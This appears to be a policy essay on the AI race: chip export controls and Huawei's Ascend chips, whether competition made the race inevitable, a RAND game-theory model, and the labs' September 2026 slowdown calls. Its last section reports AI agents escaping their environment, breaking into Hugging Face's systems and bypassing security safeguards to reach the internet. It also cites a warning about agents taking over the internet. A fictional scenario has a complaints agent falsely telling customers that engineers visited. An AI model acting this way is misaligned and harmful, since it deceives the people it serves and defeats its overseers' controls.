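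DeepSeek's experience shows that switching to Huawei's chips can cause delays but can also happen quickly. In early 2025, the company thought Huawei's chips and software were years from a real alternative to Nvidia's, according to Allen's sources. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips for training then delayed DeepSeek's next model. But by December 2026, DeepSeek was serving its V4.1 Flash model to users on Huawei's Ascend chips and had published the code for doing so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

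*DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports DeepSeek's own measurements of how far Ascend chips still lag. With few users, the chips produced text at 94% of the speed of a competing platform. Under heavy use, they managed only 33% of its throughput when reading requests and 42% when writing answers, so a company would need two to three times as many Ascend chips to serve the same number of people.

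Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips than serving users. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years. If Huawei becomes a strong competitor with DeepSeek's help, the controls will have contributed to that. But Huawei was ready to compete in 2020, so the controls may mostly have delayed a rivalry that was already coming.

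### Loosening the controls

The second Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in spring 2025, then allowed them again within months in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. It later allowed the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, supporters argued that keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software was better than pushing them towards Huawei. A more immediate reason was to restore China's shipments of essential raw materials, which Lutnick said would resume only if Nvidia's sales did.

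According to CFR's model, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. But China told its companies not to buy H200s unless they had to, and in April 2026 Lutnick said that Nvidia hadn't sold any there. At least until then, the Chinese government was restricting China's supply of H200s more tightly than the US government was.

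Allowing the sales may still have reduced the computing power available to American companies. Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. At that rate, the H200s meant for China would have delayed about 190,000 B200s. Each B200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the delayed chips would have nearly six times the capacity at Horinger. This estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers couldn't increase their output at all.

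Because of the same shortage, the controls have moved computing power from one country to another but removed little of it from the world. Since 2022 Nvidia has been able to sell every advanced chip that TSMC could make, so a chip that China can't buy goes to another buyer, usually an American company. American labs were already at the frontier, so the extra chips may even have helped the most advanced models arrive slightly sooner. The October 2022 rule shifted less computing power than intended, because 790,000 good chips still went to China in its first year.

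### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to import. By 2026 this had become one of their main sources of computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, puts this remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

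A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls (BIS, 2026). The rule requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or to those companies' subsidiaries abroad.

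Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger. Operators can't avoid it by spreading the work over several connected sites. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

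Its effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and how well it can identify the real customers. The New York Times has reported that an intermediary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had predicted that controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling.

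Early signs suggest the rule is moving computing power from Chinese customers to others. Within a week, Asian data centres were asking American companies to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. This is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but AI share prices also fell that month, so general worries about demand may have contributed.

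The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but would need a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were still as close to the frontier at release, the longer wait would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. The models might also be worse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

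These are forecasts, and the sources may have wanted to influence the policy. The delays so far also have other causes. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing other companies from training on their models' answers. The new rule took effect too late to explain much of that delay, though it could push the release into 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, researchers will find it hard to separate the effects of losing chips and losing access to those answers.

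### Controls on models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

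A 19-day withdrawal can't have affected the pace of AI much, because the models already existed and other companies' models remained available. It could matter more for safety practice, because if competitors get ahead, Anthropic can drop its own promise to pause but can't ignore an export order. The government can reverse its decisions, though, as it did over the H20.

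## Would competition have produced the same race anyway?

Competition would probably have produced some race to build AGI even without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it might have started years later and involved fewer companies. Estimating the effect of each decision separately can't settle this, because some of the decisions led to others.

### Removing several decisions together

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave Musk a reason to back OpenAI the following year. Disputes at OpenAI then led to two more competitors. Dario Amodei's group left to found Anthropic, and Musk, who had failed to win control of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would therefore not have been founded. xAI might not have been founded either, although Musk had tried to buy an AI lab before OpenAI existed and might have started a different one before 2023.

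Analysts can't simply add up the effects of linked decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that DeepMind's own work brought AGI forward by three months, OpenAI's by nine and Anthropic's by two, and that each lab could not have existed without the one before it. Removing Anthropic would then delay AGI by two months, removing OpenAI by 11 and removing DeepMind by 14. Those delays add up to 27 months, but removing all three labs would delay AGI by only 14, because the sum counts Anthropic's two months three times and OpenAI's nine months twice.

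The labs depended on each other less than that. Musk had also fallen out with Larry Page, who thought it was speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Google already had a strong AI lab in Google Brain. So Musk and Altman might have founded OpenAI even if Google had never bought DeepMind. If each later lab had a 50% chance of appearing without the one before it, removing DeepMind would delay AGI by an expected eight months (3 + 4.5 + 0.5) and removing OpenAI by ten. Adding Anthropic's two months gives a total of 20 months, which is still too high.

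Adding up separate effects can also underestimate the total, because competitors can stand in for each other. In the waiting-time model with five equal labs, removing one delays an advance by 0.25 years, so the separate effects of removing three add up to 0.75 years. But removing three at once leaves only two labs and delays the advance by 1.5 years.

Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the world would still have had Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab, Microsoft, several Chinese companies and most of the same researchers. These companies had the money and many of the methods, and some of them were already building larger language models before GPT-3. But none of them was founded to build AGI, and their managers were slow to spend heavily on scaling even after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Removing all three labs would therefore probably have delayed the race more than removing OpenAI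 alone, though probably not by decades.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, suggested in July 2026 that Altman might have prevented several rivals from forming by handling people better. Musk similarly said that month that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

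Patel's claim is plausible for Anthropic but much less so for xAI. Musk had wanted to run OpenAI himself, so a more tactful chief executive probably wouldn't have satisfied him. Sutskever's and Murati's start-ups haven't reached the frontier, so a more trusted chief executive might have meant only one fewer frontier lab. OpenAI would still have had to compete with Google, and its best researchers could have found investors whenever they wanted to leave.

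### The race as a game

The structural case is that competitors keep racing because of the rewards they face, whoever runs them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models this as a game between two countries. Each country chooses either a normal pace or a faster one with less attention to risk, without knowing what the other has chosen.

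In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B for adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control of the AI, new weapons or a war.

A country that accelerates alone can therefore expect (1 − x)A + xB − c, and its slower rival can expect xA + (1 − x)B − c. Each expects (A + B)/2 if both keep to the normal pace, and (A + B)/2 − c if both accelerate. The table uses invented numbers to show one country's payoffs under a low and a high shared cost, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2.

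| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

When the shared cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Accelerating raises its payoff from 60 to 74 if the rival holds back, and from 26 to 50 if the rival accelerates. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and receive 50 each, although each would have received 60 if both had held back.

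When the shared cost is 40, the first country to accelerate sees its payoff fall from 60 to 44, so two countries that are both holding back have no reason to change. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it will bear the shared cost anyway and a payoff of 20 is better than −4. This is a coordination game, in which either a race or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each country expects the other to do.

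The boundary between the two games is where the shared cost, c, equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 with these numbers. Trust matters only above that boundary. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it does better to hold back too when q is greater than 24/c. The country therefore needs to be more than 60% confident when c is 40, and even complete confidence isn't enough when c is 10.

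Governments could also change the game by making it less valuable to come first. If the loser's payoff rose from 20 to 70, perhaps through an agreement to share the technology, the boundary would fall to 9, and restraint could last even at a shared cost of 10. If accelerating instead gave less of an advantage, so that x rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the boundary would fall to 8. In both cases, each side would still need to be at least 80% confident that the other would show restraint.

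Companies in the same country could also avoid the race because a government can punish them for accelerating. At a shared cost of 10, a penalty above 14 would remove the gain from accelerating alone. A penalty above 24 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, so the companies wouldn't need to trust each other. Countries have no authority above them to impose such a penalty.

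Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI has probability p of not arriving, and both countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. Suppose the shared cost is again 10 and each country sticks to one strategy. If p is 0.9, mutual restraint can last only if a country earns at least 1.6 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, it must earn at least 14 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when the dangers are greatest.

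Countries that can respond to each other's past behaviour have a better chance of avoiding a race. They can agree to hold back, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This works if AGI is likely to be many rounds away, both countries are better off when neither races, and they can detect cheating.

It is unclear which game the AI companies are playing. The prize looks enormous to them. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. But *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Executives who believed that would presumably consider the shared harm very large, which would make the race mainly a problem of trust.

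Competitors might still race if each thought its own AI would be the safest. In RAND's model, the harm is the same whoever wins, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly on the belief that it matters a great deal who builds AGI. The model's other main simplifications are that AGI is certain to arrive and that there are only two players, who agree about the rewards and risks. With more players, each would have to trust more rivals.

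The model also explains why a race continues better than why it starts, because it assumes that both players already know what the prize is worth. For years most companies thought it was worth little. Suppose accelerating also costs a company 10 in chips and salaries, which the single-round model leaves out. If being first is worth only 30 and being second 20, accelerating adds just 3 to a company's expected reward, so it should hold back even if a rival is already spending heavily. Companies responded to GPT-3 much like this. If the value of being first then rises to 100, accelerating adds 24, more than the combined 10 in spending and 10 in shared risk.

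ChatGPT seems to have changed companies' beliefs about the prize in this way, so earlier decisions partly created the incentives behind the race. Another success would probably have eventually shown companies how large the prize was, so those decisions mainly affected when the race began.

### Musk's two claims

In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk said that founding OpenAI had sped up AI, which he had not intended. He said he had wanted a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Then Anthropic came out of OpenAI and took the lead. Musk concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so he could either be sad about it or join in.

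Both claims can be true if Google, Microsoft and others would have started racing a few years later without OpenAI. In that case, founding OpenAI changed when the race began but not whether it would happen. But Musk can't also conclude that his choices make no difference to the pace of AI, because by his own account one of them did.

Musk's evidence for the second claim is weak. In each of his examples, somebody set up another well-funded lab, so it isn't surprising that progress sped up. His description of Google as a near-monopoly even suggests that AI might have developed more slowly without OpenAI. Google was cautious about releasing chatbots until a competitor forced it to respond. Musk also runs one of the companies in the race, which gives him a reason to think staying out would have been pointless.

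He doesn't seem to believe that companies are entirely helpless. He proposed that the leading labs get a week or two to examine each other's models before release. That would require rivals to cooperate even though each had an interest in releasing its product first.

### Was a race inevitable?

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. One argument in his biography of Hassabis is that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American companies. One reviewer wasn't sure whether this was Mallaby's own opinion or Hassabis's, but thought it was wrong for two reasons.

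The reviewer objects on historical grounds that China had little to do with how the race began. In Mallaby's own account, Musk and Altman started it for reasons that seem unrelated to China, including distrust of Google. The reviewer suspects that people who want to compete for less noble reasons use China as an excuse.

The record from those years mostly supports the reviewer. The rival in Altman's 2015 email to Musk was Google, and the large Chinese companies weren't prioritising language models even in 2020. China became a stronger reason to keep racing after DeepSeek's success in 2025. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as Curi and colleagues report. That may fairly describe the pressure in 2026, but it can't explain what happened in 2015. American progress also helped create the Chinese competition,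 since DeepSeek and others learned from American models.

The reviewer also points to nuclear treaties, which show that countries can cooperate even when they are more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The treaties are a good argument against the claim that the race can't be slowed, but they are weaker evidence that it could have been avoided, because the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

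Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear agreements and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals restraining themselves once they recognised a shared danger. The Soviet Union, however, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention, which had no system of inspections. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips are doing. An agreement on AI would therefore require countries to accept inspectors or monitoring equipment inside their data centres.

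It is also easier to argue that competition in general was inevitable than that the race that took place was. Several rich companies would surely have competed to sell AI. A race in which most of the leaders say they are trying to build something that could kill everyone seems much less certain, because it depended on a small group of people who took AGI seriously long before most companies did.

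### A world without safety-minded labs

One online thought experiment removes that group altogether. In its alternative history, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, so there is no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet still succeeds, and Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies still develop transformers, mainly for practical jobs such as translation, but companies are slow to try much larger models.

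In this scenario, cloud companies sell crude language models as one more computing service. They see little reason to pay for training on human preferences, so customers work around the models' faults. Most people learn about the technology only in 2025, when it takes over office work such as answering customer complaints. Hobbyists discover the benefits of scaling before the large companies, but can't afford to scale very far. The companies quietly copy the idea and fund it themselves, so no public investment boom alerts anyone.

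A telecoms company's AI agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, falsely tells customers that engineers have already visited their homes and found nothing wrong. The company apologises and installs better monitoring, but nobody asks what a more capable system might do with a badly chosen goal. By 2027 companies are spending billions of dollars on models and running them on that year's chips. Progress then becomes explosive, and people begin to worry about safety when it is probably too late.

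In the scenario, language models arrive years late, but because of an overhang, very powerful AI still arrives at about the same time as in a well-known forecast for the real world. People therefore have less time to prepare. If the scenario is right, the safety-minded labs gave people more years with language models before the most dangerous stage, even though they started the race earlier.

A story like this can show that a later start doesn't necessarily mean more time to prepare, but not that such a future was likely, and its author says it isn't evidence. It also changes far more of history than a minimal rewrite would. People were worrying about machines more intelligent than humans decades before DeepMind, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, so someone would probably have warned of the danger as the models improved.

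Much of the late acceleration depends on chip supply. In the story, the makers of EUV equipment license their technology to several companies during the pandemic, so chip supply grows quickly even though AI companies aren't yet buying much. Without that convenient event, the latecomers would have had fewer chips available.

The story also depends on methods improving while few people are working on large models. In it, companies train models the size of GPT-4 for several million dollars instead of $100 million or more. A fall from $100 million to $5 million is 20-fold. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall only fourfold in four years, and better methods would have to cut the cost by another factor of five. Methods have actually improved faster than that, but largely because the labs missing from the story were working on them.

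The scenario probably exaggerates the neglect of human feedback as well. Companies that sell chatbots want them to be polite and useful, and Google was paying people to rate its chatbot's answers before ChatGPT came out. Commercial pressure would have led companies to some of the same techniques, but it is less likely to have led them to study dangers their products didn't yet pose.

In his second essay on pacing AI, Amodei describes one way a lab can spread safety practices. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always then take more interest in those practices. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is believable, and nobody in the imagined world would have had a reason to ask recruits to do this.

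He also admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that it could have set an example from second place. A fairer comparison might be with a world where safety-minded labs stayed slightly behind the leaders, which the scenario leaves out.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

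In September 2026 the heads of several leading labs said they wanted AI development to slow down. Their later behaviour is a rare test of whether leaders can resist competitive pressure.

The calls came after an August in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

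In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei warned that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Seven weeks earlier, Musk had told The Economist that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to.

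Amodei's plan follows the logic of the coordination game. The only step he said Anthropic would take alone was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. This doesn't slow anything down, but it could let rivals check whether a company is keeping its promises. He left limits on the rate of progress to a later step that companies in democratic countries would take together, and said some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A third step would involve authoritarian governments.

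Altman promised to give outside evaluators access too. Anthropic has since begun working with them, and a White House agreement with AI companies recommended similar steps. These are real changes in safety practice, but a company sacrifices much less by making them than by giving up a lead.

Slowing down has been harder. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted within days that putting the agreement into practice would be more difficult than reaching it. In November, the outlet's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. Much of that work presumably began before September, so this doesn't prove that Amodei ignored his own advice. But the best models kept improving. Google caught up with Anthropic in October, and Anthropic had released a better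 model by early December.

The companies did delay some work. In September, OpenAI put off training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

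OpenAI's delay is weak evidence that leaders can resist competition, because a company that has just lost control of a model has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and no rival had promised to do the same. A delay of several weeks is also risky when rivals catch up so quickly. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, since researchers can keep using older models in the meantime.

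Slowing down has commercial costs too. The pledges worried some start-ups that buy the companies' models, as Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. OpenAI also decided to delay selling shares to the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Critics offer less flattering explanations for the calls. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A leading company can benefit from rules that hold back its rivals, but that doesn't explain why it would delay its own next model, unless it expected the goodwill to outweigh the lost time.

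The structural view can explain much of this episode without giving individual leaders much credit. The attack on Hugging Face raised everyone's estimate of the shared danger at the same time, and public anger made restraint more attractive. In RAND's terms, the payoffs changed, and simultaneous promises gave each company more reason to trust the others. But the payoffs didn't fully determine what each company did, and Anthropic chose to go further than it had to.

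Even so, the delays so far have lasted weeks or a few months, about as long as it takes a rival to catch up. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would keep waiting after January if another company took the lead.
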